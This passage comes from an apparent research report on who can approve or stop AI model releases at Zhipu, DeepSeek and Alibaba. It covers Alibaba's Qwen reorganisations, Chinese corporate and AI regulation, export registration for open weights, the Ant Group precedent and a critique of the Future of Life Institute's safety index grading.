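Directors probably do not approve individual models. The full board held four meetings that year and the Compliance and Risk Committee held three, but Alibaba updated the Qwen family three times in the three months before it published its annual report. The board leaves daily business to the executives, though it could set a policy on releases or replace Wu.

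Alibaba also has a technology ethics committee, which Cheng Li, then its chief technology officer, announced in September 2022. Its members were managers from several departments, and outside experts advised it. The announcement came before Alibaba released its first Qwen model, so it is poor evidence of whether the committee now reviews releases or could block one. If the members are still managers, they ultimately answer to Wu.

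Alibaba earned its whistleblowing points in the Index for a 2014 code, but employees have newer reporting channels. According to Alibaba, they must report suspected violations to the heads of legal affairs and of internal audit and compliance. The board's Audit Committee also sets up procedures for confidential, anonymous complaints, but these cover accounting and auditing. A researcher worried about an unsafe model would have to use the general channel, where reports go to managers.

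### Where is the Qwen team?

At the start of 2026, the Qwen team, whose technical leader was Lin Junyang, belonged to Tongyi Laboratory, Alibaba's AI research arm. According to LeMagIT's *Alibaba change de stratégie IA et perd les têtes pensantes de Qwen*, Zhou Jingren ran the laboratory and was also chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, while Wu was chief executive of both Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud. The line of authority therefore ran from Wu through Zhou to Lin.

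Lin and three other important members of the Qwen team announced their resignations on 3 March. Managers had reportedly planned to split up the team and merge its parts with other groups in the laboratory. The team had also struggled to get enough computing power. At a crisis meeting the next day, managers admitted that they had communicated badly, according to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which LeMagIT cites. Lin was the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year, as The Standard's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI focused business group* notes.

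Alibaba then reorganized its AI work four times in just over three months:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who led the model work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | New task force on foundation models | Eddie Wu, Wu Zeming and Zhou Jingren coordinated it, and Zhou kept the laboratory |
| 16 March | Tongyi Laboratory and four other AI units formed Alibaba Token Hub | Wu headed the new group |
| 8 April | Tongyi became a business unit, and Wu set up a group technology committee | Zhou headed the unit and Wu headed the committee |
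| 8 June | Tongyi merged with an AI lab from the e-commerce business to form Token Foundry | Wu took direct charge, and Zhou became chief scientist |

The first three changes are well documented. Alibaba announced the task force in a letter to staff, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). It announced Token Hub in a public statement, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026), and again in a press release, Zawya's *Alibaba positions for accelerated AI growth in second half of 2026* (2026). Wu set out the April changes in a memo, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). In the same memo, he gave Zhou's job at Alibaba Cloud to Li Feifei, so the Qwen lab and the cloud business's technology no longer had the same leader.

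*Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter for Wu's direct leadership of Token Foundry after the June change. 聯合新聞網's *阿里巴巴AI架構再調整！成立Token Foundry事業部 CEO吳泳銘直管* reports it as part of a company announcement. Zhou, who built the Tongyi team from nothing, now heads a new institute for longer-term AI research. His move removed an experienced manager from between Wu and the researchers.

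Liu Dayiheng, who previously ran the first stage of Qwen's training, joined that reporting line in September as head of the Qwen language models. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* cites two employees for the appointment, and the programme of Alibaba's annual cloud conference gave him that title within Token Foundry, according to *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026). Liu can probably delay a model that isn't technically ready. If he wanted to delay one on safety grounds and Wu disagreed, Wu would probably prevail because of his position.

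Changes and rumours have continued. In June, Alibaba replaced the head of DingTalk, its workplace app, after a debate over AI strategy, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (2026). On 27 November, the Qwen team denied that Zhou Hao, who leads the later stages of training, had left, and said it would sue the online publisher behind the claim, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). Frequent changes like these make it harder for outsiders, and perhaps employees, to know who would raise a safety objection.

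### Commercial pressure and open release

The reorganizations gave Wu responsibility for both building the models and making money from them. Token Hub includes both the lab that trains the models and the business that sells access to them. Its stated purpose is to "create, deliver, and apply tokens", which are the small pieces of text or other data that models process and that providers use to calculate customers' bills. AI products brought in almost 9.0 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, 30 percent of Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers, according to 聯合新聞網.

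Wu also has a personal interest in the share price. In November 2025 Alibaba granted him options on 24 million shares, without performance targets. Half vest over three years and half over six, so he has some reason to avoid a disaster that would hurt the company later. But a safety delay would cost money in a business he is responsible for growing.

Wu's position also gives him the strongest influence over whether Alibaba publishes model weights. Lin had shaped the open-source strategy, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him*. When Lin left, Wu announced the task force and the company said it would "double down on open source". LeMagIT reported that observers feared the opposite, because the reorganization was meant to speed up commercial use of the models. Senior management made the commitment and could presumably change it.

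Alibaba's decisions to publish models have a wide reach. LeMagIT reports more than a billion downloads of Qwen models and cites Alibaba Cloud's count of over 200,000 models derived from Tongyi's work.

### The two safety teams

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a "two-layered safety strategy", one layer in the Qwen team and the other in the group's security team. The institute cites no document for this in its summary of Alibaba's progress. Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so the description probably comes from the company's public material.

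A second team could be a useful check because it does not share the Qwen team's release targets. How much it helps depends on when it sees a model and whether its objections can delay publication. If the security team objected to a release, anyone in Token Foundry who still wanted it could appeal to Wu, who has authority over both teams. The arrangement therefore protects more against a mistake by the researchers than against a decision by the chief executive.

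The institute found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. This disclosure is a good sign about testing, but a company can publish such results and still leave the release decision entirely to its executives.

### What does "Alibaba Cloud" mean?

The Index grades "Alibaba Cloud", a name that could refer to a legal entity or a business division. The parent's board and the Qwen lab are in other parts of the group:

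| Part of Alibaba | What it is | Who owns or leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Group Holding Limited | The listed Cayman parent, with the board, its committees and the code of ethics | Public shareholders own it; Tsai chairs it and Wu is chief executive |
| Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. | A Chinese entity that helps to operate the cloud business | Two Chinese firms own it, and Alibaba controls it by contract |
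| Cloud Intelligence Group | The division that sells computing and AI services | Wu was its chief executive in March 2026 |
| Token Foundry, inside Token Hub | The unit that develops Qwen | Wu leads it |

The label "Alibaba Cloud" already fit poorly when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Alibaba had moved the Qwen lab into Token Hub in March, and since April the lab and Alibaba Cloud had had different technical heads. In its annual report, Alibaba describes cloud computing as infrastructure and places the models in Token Hub. A panellist who took the label literally would have graded a division that sells Qwen but no longer develops it.

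The institute did not consistently treat Alibaba Cloud as separate from its parent. It used the parent's code of ethics as evidence on whistleblowing, but marked oversight for Alibaba Cloud "Not applicable", although the parent has a risk committee with an independent majority. Grading the whole group would have been more consistent and would have made the parent's board relevant. The institute could also have graded the Qwen lab alone, but then the parent's general code would be weak evidence of how the lab handles safety concerns.

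The annual report came out two weeks before the deadline, so the panel could have had the information about the board, the Partnership and Token Hub. This information might not have changed the D- for governance, since none of these documents gives a safety team power over a release. But panellists would have learned that Wu leads the AI business and that independent directors oversee him.

### The golden share and the US allegations

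The best-known state stake in an Alibaba business is in Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, a digital media subsidiary. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund linked to China's internet regulator had taken 1 percent of the company. The newspaper's unnamed sources said this golden share was meant to tighten control of content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. A state representative on the subsidiary's board would have no obvious authority over the lab that develops Qwen, which is elsewhere in the group.

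Alibaba reports that Chinese citizens ultimately own or control the firms that hold its VIEs. This is evidence that Hangzhou Yunyi's 1 percent stake in Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. is not another golden share, although state funds often buy stakes of that size. Hangzhou Yunyi seems to have joined after Hangzhou Zhenxi by subscribing for new capital, since the cloud company's registered capital is about 1.01 billion yuan and Zhenxi's 99 percent comes to exactly 1 billion.

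In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that made more serious claims about the cloud business. The memo claimed that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets, gave the authorities access to customer data such as internet addresses and payment records, and provided AI services. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false. The Future of Life Institute noted in Summer 2026 that Alibaba Cloud denied US allegations of military ties.

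The memo's claims are about data and services, so they do not identify anyone outside Alibaba who approves Qwen releases. If true, though, they would make it harder to believe that Wu could refuse a request from the authorities to change, withhold or release a model.

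## What power do Chinese law and the Communist Party have inside a company, whoever owns it?

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, halt a share listing or unwind a takeover without owning any of the company. They have less power over decisions inside a private company, at least on paper. No law gives the Communist Party a vote on whether a private company releases a model, and the checks required before a public launch deal mainly with political and other unlawful content. But in October 2026 the government began to require registration before some AI technology goes abroad, which could also give officials a say over open-weight releases.

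Four sets of rules matter most:

| Rules | Who answers for them inside the company | Who can refuse approval | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Law, revised in 2023 | Directors, senior managers and actual controllers | The board or shareholders | Loyalty and care towards the company |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | The project leader and an ethics committee | The committee, with outside experts for some projects | Harm to people, fairness, human control and public order |
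| Generative AI assessment and filing, since August 2023 | The legal representative and the managers in charge of the assessment | The internet regulator | Unlawful and politically sensitive content |
| Technology export rules, October 2026 draft | The exporting company | Commerce officials, for technology that needs a licence | Strategic technology and cyberattacks |

### Directors, controllers and Party organisations

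The National People's Congress's *Company Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) took effect in July 2024. It applies to companies established in mainland China, so it covers Zhipu, DeepSeek and the Chinese subsidiaries of Alibaba, but not the board of Alibaba's parent company in the Cayman Islands.

Article 18 of China's Company Law provides for Party organisations inside companies and obliges companies to provide the conditions they need to operate. The Party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever at least three Party members work. In a private company, the organisation promotes Party policy, guides and supervises the firm's compliance with the law, and looks after employees' interests. The board does not need the Party organisation's consent for business decisions.

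Under Article 170, Party organisations in state-controlled companies exercise leadership and discuss major business matters. None of the three developers is state-controlled, because state investors hold only small minority stakes in Zhipu and DeepSeek and no controlling stake in Alibaba. A Party secretary in a private firm can still be influential, especially one who is also a senior executive or has close ties to the local government, but that influence depends on the person, and outsiders have little way to measure it.

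Directors owe the company loyalty and diligence. Article 180 extends both duties to an actual controller who runs the company without being a director. Under Article 192, a controller who orders a director to harm the company or its shareholders shares the liability. Liang would therefore be answerable for his orders at DeepSeek whatever his title. These duties protect the company and its shareholders. People harmed by a model have a narrower claim under Article 191, which makes directors and senior managers liable if, in doing their jobs, they harm others deliberately or through gross negligence.

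Article 20 requires companies to take full account of employees, consumers, other stakeholders and the public interest. This weakens the idea behind the Index's structure criterion, that directors of ordinary companies may have to put shareholders first. Directors of a Chinese company who delayed a dangerous model could cite the article in their defence. But the article permits caution more than it compels it, because it gives the public no easy way to sue directors who release such a model.

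In practice, companies and stock exchanges use the term "actual controller" for investors, families and parent companies. The definition includes control through "other arrangements", so it could in theory cover an official who pressed a company to act, but it probably would not make a regulator liable for an informal instruction.

The law also affects who can commit a company to a release. Under Article 11 of the National People's Congress text, a company cannot enforce its internal limits on the legal representative's powers against an outsider who acted in good faith. If DeepSeek's legal representative, Pei Tian, signed a licence with such an outsider that Liang had forbidden, DeepSeek would probably have to honour it.

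### Ethics committees

China has required ethics committees for some research since December 2023. The subjects that need review include AI models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life, according to a summary in the translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ten government departments issued more detailed measures for AI in early April 2026. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". The final version dropped that phrase, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) by Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group in Beijing and Singapore.

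Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the measures in full. The project leader must give the committee a plan, a description of the data and algorithms, a risk assessment and an emergency plan before starting a project that may pose ethical risks. At least five members must attend the meeting, including people with expertise in AI, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. The leader can appeal within three working days, but only to the same committee. The committee must review approved projects at least once a year, and it can suspend or end them.

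A committee with these powers could block a model the chief executive wanted. Under the 2023 rules, two-thirds of the members present must support a decision, so two dissenters at a five-person meeting could prevent approval. The committee must include at least one person from outside the organisation.

But the company chooses the committee's members and pays for its work. The measures require the company to ensure that the committee can operate independently, but do not specify how. The careers of employees on the committee may still depend on the executive whose project they are reviewing, as was probably true of the managers on Alibaba's 2022 ethics committee.

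The timing is also a weakness, because a committee approves a research project before it starts, when nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do. The leader must report changes in risk, and the committee could then intervene, but the measures do not require a separate vote before release.

Some projects need a second review by outside experts, which provincial authorities organise for private companies. The current list of these projects covers systems that merge humans and machines, models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and highly autonomous systems used where safety or health is at risk. A powerful chatbot could count as a model that can influence public opinion. However, a project can skip the expert review if it already goes through a registration or approval process that includes ethical requirements. Many chatbots are probably exempt because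 they go through the filing process for generative AI.

The measures partly cover catastrophic risk. Committees must consider whether people can control a system and whether it would withstand extreme conditions, but the measures contain no test of whether a model could help with biological weapons or evade human control. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, summarises the committees' task as checking that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

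Companies must register their committees on a national platform and report on the committees' work every year, so the government should know who sits on them. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published any decision in which a committee blocked a model, so the public cannot tell whether these committees use their powers.

The measures took effect two months before the Index's evidence deadline, but the Future of Life Institute recorded no applicable binding national rules for its Risk Governance indicator. Its statement that China lacks a framework for protecting whistleblowers is better supported, because the measures require channels for reporting ethics violations but contain no protection against retaliation.

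### Filing before a public launch

A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must follow interim measures that took effect in August 2023. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must assess the service's security and file the service with the authorities. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include general chatbots. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examine the application first, and the national office then reviews it. Either can delay the launch by asking for changes.

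A February 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets out what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones.

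Under the same document, a company that carries out its own assessment must have the report signed by its legal representative, the manager in charge of the whole assessment, and the manager in charge of its legal part. At DeepSeek, Pei would have to sign, but Liang might not. The signatures show who answers to the regulator but not who inside the company decided to launch.

Political content is central to this system. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, explains that the 2023 measures require providers to follow core socialist values and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, cites a July 2026 report that found technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. In its 2024 document, TC260 also asked developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication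 and help with biological or chemical weapons, but set no pass mark for them.

Newer policies deal more directly with loss of control. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, three government bodies told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) in May 2026 to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The article also says that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, but has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

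The filing rules have a large gap for open-weight models because they do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the mainland public. A company could probably publish weights for developers to download before filing a chatbot based on them.

### A new check on open weights

The government moved towards closing that gap on 16 October 2026, when it proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of controlled technology exports, many of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to begin registering such exports immediately, while the government was still collecting comments on the draft. The duty to register applies when a company sells or licenses technology abroad, or transfers its ownership or control to a foreign entity.

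An open-weight release licenses the model to anyone who downloads it, including people abroad, so it could require registration. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their technology by 22 October, according to a post from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, relayed in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If the post is accurate, DeepSeek now has to deal with officials before at least some releases, even though Liang has almost all the votes.

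The post also said companies could offer restricted models abroad through websites and through APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. The rules would therefore affect who can hold a copy of the model more than who can use it.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August.

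This is the strongest recent evidence that official signals affect releases, but it doesn't prove officials ordered any of these changes. Zhipu's review came two months before the export proposal, and Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. The companies may also have feared misuse, since the security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

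### Party committees and small state stakes

At the end of 2017, the Party's Organization Department counted Party organisations in 73.1 percent of companies outside the state sector. That figure is a poor measure of their influence, because a small branch that organises study sessions counts the same as a committee led by a senior executive.

Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) offers better evidence on formal power. It examines how companies listed in mainland China changed their articles of association between 2015 and 2018, when the Party was telling state-owned firms to write its role into those documents. About 90 percent of state-owned firms did so, compared with about 6 percent of private firms, which the policy did not cover. Private firms with political connections were more likely to make the change. The provisions ranged from symbolic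 references to requirements that the board consult the Party committee on major decisions.

The study suggests that few private companies give the Party a formal role in decisions. It cannot rule out informal influence, because a Party secretary can call the chief executive without a clause in the company's articles. It also covers only listed companies, and ends before the official campaign against technology companies began in late 2020.

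Local governments can also place officials close to managers. In 2019, Hangzhou announced that it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, and presented this as a service to help businesses deal with the government. These officials could also tell a company what the city wanted and report the company's plans to the city, but there is no public evidence that any have taken part in decisions about Qwen.

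Golden shares give the state a more formal position. In April 2021, an investment company with several state owners, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. One director cannot outvote the other two, so the stake's importance depends on any special rights in the subsidiary's articles of association and on the authority of the officials behind it. Known golden shares, including the one in Alibaba's digital media subsidiary, are mostly in businesses that publish news, video or social media, which suggests that the state has mainly wanted to control content.

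Systematic evidence on golden shares is scarce because companies rarely publish their terms, but economists have measured state investment more broadly. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Chong-En Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses registration records for all Chinese companies to trace private owners who invested alongside state-owned firms, directly or through other private owners. These owners' share of registered capital rose by almost 20 percentage points between 2000 and 2019.

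Bai and colleagues found that the largest private owners were the most likely to have direct state partners. The researchers think these ties mainly benefit private businesses, for example by helping them get round barriers that other firms face. A state stake can therefore be a sign that officials have done a company favours, as well as a sign that they have some hold over it.

### Requests, licences and chips

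Officials often act through requests and meetings, and a company that ignores a request can be penalized. Before DiDi, a ride-hailing company, listed in New York in 2021, the internet regulator had suggested that it delay the listing and examine its data security, according to press reports at the time. DiDi had no explicit order to stop, and it listed on 30 June. Two days later the regulator opened a security review, and it soon had DiDi's app removed from Chinese app stores. In July 2022, it fined the company just over 8 billion yuan and two of its top executives 1 million yuan each.

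DiDi's managers had a choice, since they completed the listing. But other executives now have good reason to treat a suggestion as an order, particularly when they cannot tell how strongly senior leaders support it. If a company quietly complies, outsiders may see only that its managers changed a plan.

The state can also influence companies by controlling their access to computing power. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the internet regulator had told large technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Such an instruction can determine how quickly a company trains its next model, even if officials do not care when that model is released. Local governments also help finance data centres and subsidise access to them, which gives smaller developers a reason to stay on good terms with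 officials.

The Chinese state has less leverage as a customer than as a regulator, even over a company like Zhipu. A government buyer can normally withhold only its own purchases, while the internet regulator can stop a service from being offered to the public anywhere in mainland China.

### The halted listing of Ant Group

The clearest case of officials overriding a company's decision is Ant Group, the financial technology company that runs the payment app Alipay. Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, which Jack Ma controlled. Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, which would have been the largest initial share sale in history. Its board had approved the plan, both exchanges had cleared it, and investors had ordered shares.

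On 24 October, Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and accused Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality. On 2 November, the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma, along with Ant's chairman and its chief executive. They also published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of the loans they issued jointly with banks. Ant's own balance sheet held only about 2 percent of the lending it arranged, so the rules threatened its business model.

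The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. It cited the meeting and the change in regulation, and said Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt the IPO.

Officials halted Ant's listing by using their authority over the stock market and lending. They did not need a Party committee or state-appointed director to vote against the board. State ownership cannot explain the decision, because the national social security fund and other state investors held shares in Ant and stood to gain from the listing.

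Observers disagree about the motive. Ma's speech probably affected the timing, because the regulators acted only nine days later, after the listing had passed its formal checks. They also had a serious financial concern, because Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried most of the risk. Both explanations can be true, since Ma's public challenge could have persuaded senior leaders to back regulators who already wanted tighter rules.

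The intervention eventually changed who controlled the company. Ant agreed to reorganise under closer financial supervision, and in January 2023 it announced that Ma would give up control, cutting his voting power from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan that July.

Officials would have found it harder to intervene in an AI release this way before October 2026. Ant needed approval on a known date, whereas a developer could publish weights without warning. Export registration gives officials an earlier chance to object. In 2026 they also forced Meta to unwind its completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots, but they could not reverse the publication of weights.

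### How much control does the state have?

In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue that ownership is a poor guide to the state's relationship with a Chinese company. Large private firms, like state-owned ones, receive subsidies, have privileged access to markets and close ties to officials, and carry out government policy. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private companies had belonged to state or Party-linked bodies, such as legislatures and advisory conferences.

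They also found that the state often struggles to control the firms it owns, and that successful private owners use political connections to win favours, so their argument does not mean that the state directs every large company. A founder's seat in a legislature could show that the Party influences the founder, that the founder influences officials, or both.

Milhaupt's later work with Lin complicates the claim, because the gap between 90 and 6 percent in their sample shows that ownership strongly affects whether the Party gets a formal role in a company's governance. Ownership may matter less when officials want something badly enough to use licences or fines, as they did with Ant.

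In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the Party's political survival and national security have come to matter more in economic policy than growth alone. They call this system party-state capitalism, and point to Party organisations in private firms, state investment in those firms, and pressure on business leaders to show political loyalty. On this view, the Ant case is part of a lasting change in how the Party treats private business.

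Angela Huyue Zhang gives more weight to disagreement within government and to companies' ability to bargain. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes a system in which top leaders set broad goals, agencies interpret them, and companies lobby for lenient treatment. Leaders often lack good information about emerging problems, so a long period of weak enforcement can end in a sudden crackdown. Agencies may then act too harshly to prove their loyalty, until leaders respond to the economic damage by easing enforcement.

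A dispute from 2015 supports her account. China's commerce regulator published a report accusing Alibaba of failing to stop sales of fake goods. Alibaba publicly attacked the official responsible and announced a formal complaint. Within days the regulator withdrew the report and said it was only a record of a meeting, with no legal force. The episode shows that a large private firm could sometimes win against an agency, though few companies would have tried this after 2020.

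The disagreement is partly about different periods and decisions. Pearson and colleagues explain why companies have become more careful about politics, while Zhang better explains why enforcement is so uneven. Recent AI policy partly fits the pattern she describes. For several years officials let companies publish the weights of increasingly capable models, then introduced export registration with immediate effect. But they quickly approved DeepSeek and MiniMax, so the intervention was far milder than the campaign that followed the Ant case.

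Neither account implies that officials approve each model in detail. An executive can decide on most releases while knowing that officials could intervene if one embarrassed the government or threatened national security. Knowing this should make the executive more careful about the risks officials care about, but it does much less to prevent dangers that officials have not noticed or do not rank highly.

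### The industry's safety commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The full text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) already calls for a responsible leader and safety teams, as does the July 2025 pledge that the Index quotes. The companies also promised to test models before releasing or updating them, protect data and infrastructure, describe their models' limits, and study the risks of advanced systems.

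Zhipu signed through its Beijing company and Alibaba through Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. The English list also includes a Beijing company called "DeepQuest", a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. The signatories are therefore individual companies within each group, and it is unclear from the text whether the leader they appoint must have authority over the whole group's models.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, traces the commitments to an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, a research academy under the same ministry, announced them. The commitments are voluntary, but this official backing gives companies more reason to take them seriously. Singer also notes that the alliance's earlier pledges and recommendations laid foundations for binding rules on recommendation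 algorithms and deepfakes.

The Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul commitments that Zhipu signed earlier in 2024, but it does not include the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. Under it, companies should define "realistic safety risk baselines" and adopt appropriate measures. It does not specify what a company must do if a model exceeds its baseline, or whether the designated leader can overrule the chief executive.

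In July 2025, CAICT and several partners released an expanded version, with more on international cooperation and the risks of advanced AI. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reported that CAICT planned to promote compliance through company disclosures, tests and verification. Sources conflict on whether DeepSeek joined this version. The Index treats Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba as signatories, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found DeepSeek conspicuously absent.

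One possible explanation, from a reader's comment below the article, is that the July document was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The commenter also says that DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed that month how they had carried out the original promises, and links to a CAICT page. Such disclosures would be the most relevant evidence of follow-through at DeepSeek, but a company's own account would still need checking against the names, powers and decisions of its safety staff.

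Other steps companies have taken since signing are easier to confirm but less relevant to who can stop a model. Thirteen Chinese companies later signed separate commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* listed a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud business had signed the original commitments almost two years earlier. Zhipu has a Safety Center and Alibaba has two safety teams, so both have at least part of the organisation they promised. None of the three has publicly named the leader the first commitment calls for.

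## Do the criteria find where authority lies?

The criteria only partly show where authority lies. Under its two main governance indicators, the Future of Life Institute looks for published rules that limit a company's managers and shareholders. It found none at Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the companies' filings don't contradict that finding. But the institute doesn't record who the managers and shareholders are, so a panellist could grade DeepSeek without learning that Liang Wenfeng controls nearly all its votes.

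### The case for the criteria

Identifying who is in charge doesn't show whether anything restrains them. Liang can stop a DeepSeek model, but he can also release one over everybody's objections, and no public rule sets out when he should do either. Critics who say the Index overlooks his veto have to explain why an unrestrained veto deserves a good grade.

The entry "For-profit company" leaves out a great deal, but the institute was looking only for a binding commitment to safety, and more research on the three companies would probably not have found one. Zhipu's founders have agreed to vote together, but not to put safety first. Alibaba's partners have a duty to promote a business mission, and DeepSeek has not published its articles of association.

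The institute also has a good reason to insist on public evidence. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't tell when managers break a rule that only insiders know about. Companies lose little by publishing such a rule, since naming the person who approves releases reveals nothing about how a model works. The companies could add details in the survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said its staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to the AFP report *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, published by NDTV.

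The results also do not suggest that the criteria single out Chinese companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral received the same label for their legal structure, and Mistral had the lowest overall score, 0.33. The three failing companies came from three different regions. The Future of Life Institute also gave panellists its summaries of Chinese rules, partly to reduce bias against companies under a different system.

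The panel's sharpest criticism was that full deference to government on existential safety is "complete passivity". The criticism is strong because regulators depend on developers for information. The developer trains the model, chooses which dangerous abilities to test for, and can use the model internally before officials see it. If the developer isn't looking for signs that a model could escape human control, officials may have nothing to act on. Zhipu's policy of reporting models that exceed its risk limit would help only if its tests cover the right dangers.

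### Founders and officials

Safeguards against impatient investors would do little at a company whose founder controls the votes.

If DeepSeek were a Delaware public benefit corporation, its entry in the Index would look better, and a panellist who valued legal form would have grounds to raise its grade. But almost nobody independent of Liang could enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose. In an unlisted Delaware company, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce that duty. Liang votes nearly all of DeepSeek's shares, and the state AI fund, the only outsider known to hold any directly, is far below the threshold.

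In the Index's defence, its definitions are broader than its examples. The structure indicator covers constraints on managers as well as shareholders, and Risk Governance covers independent oversight of whoever makes the decision. A trust with the power to remove Liang would count in DeepSeek's favour under both. Panellists can therefore mark a company down for concentrating power in its founder, but they need to know about it, and the DeepSeek entry contained no information on this.

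This reply works less well for officials. A company's charter cannot stop a regulator from suspending its service or telephoning its chief executive, so it would be unfair to grade the charter on that. Officials might also block a dangerous model, or press a company to release one quickly for national prestige. A panellist who knows only a company's legal form cannot judge which is more likely.

The institute could deal with this by describing the officials' powers without grading the company on them. The introduction to the grading sheets already describes these powers in general terms. But panellists lacked information connecting them to particular companies, such as the fact that Zhipu has 24-hour contacts with government agencies and state funds among its shareholders.

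### When a blank counts as zero

Panellists must grade a whole domain even when most of its entries are empty, and how they treat the blanks can decide the grade. Suppose a panellist thinks Zhipu's ownership structure deserves a C (2.0) and finds nothing on the other three governance indicators. Zhipu gets a C for the domain if the panellist leaves out the blanks, but an F (0.5) if the panellist counts them as zeros and averages all four. The institute's instructions allow either method because they don't set weights.

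A good argument for counting missing information as zero is that it removes the incentive to hide a poor policy. If missing information didn't lower a company's score, Alibaba would have gained by keeping its old code of ethics private, because the code earned 0.5 out of 10 for whistleblowing.

The argument is convincing for whistleblowing policies, which companies can publish or withhold, but much less so for board oversight at Zhipu and Alibaba. Both companies had described their boards in stock exchange filings, so an empty entry penalises them for putting the information in a different document.

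However, the panel gave little credit for a framework alone. xAI has published one, but reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found that it named no decision-maker or oversight body. xAI received a D for Safety Frameworks, one step above the D- that Zhipu and Alibaba received without a framework. The blanks therefore probably put the two Chinese companies only slightly behind xAI. They put them further behind Meta, which named an executive who approves deployment and received a C-.

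### Grades that move when authority does not

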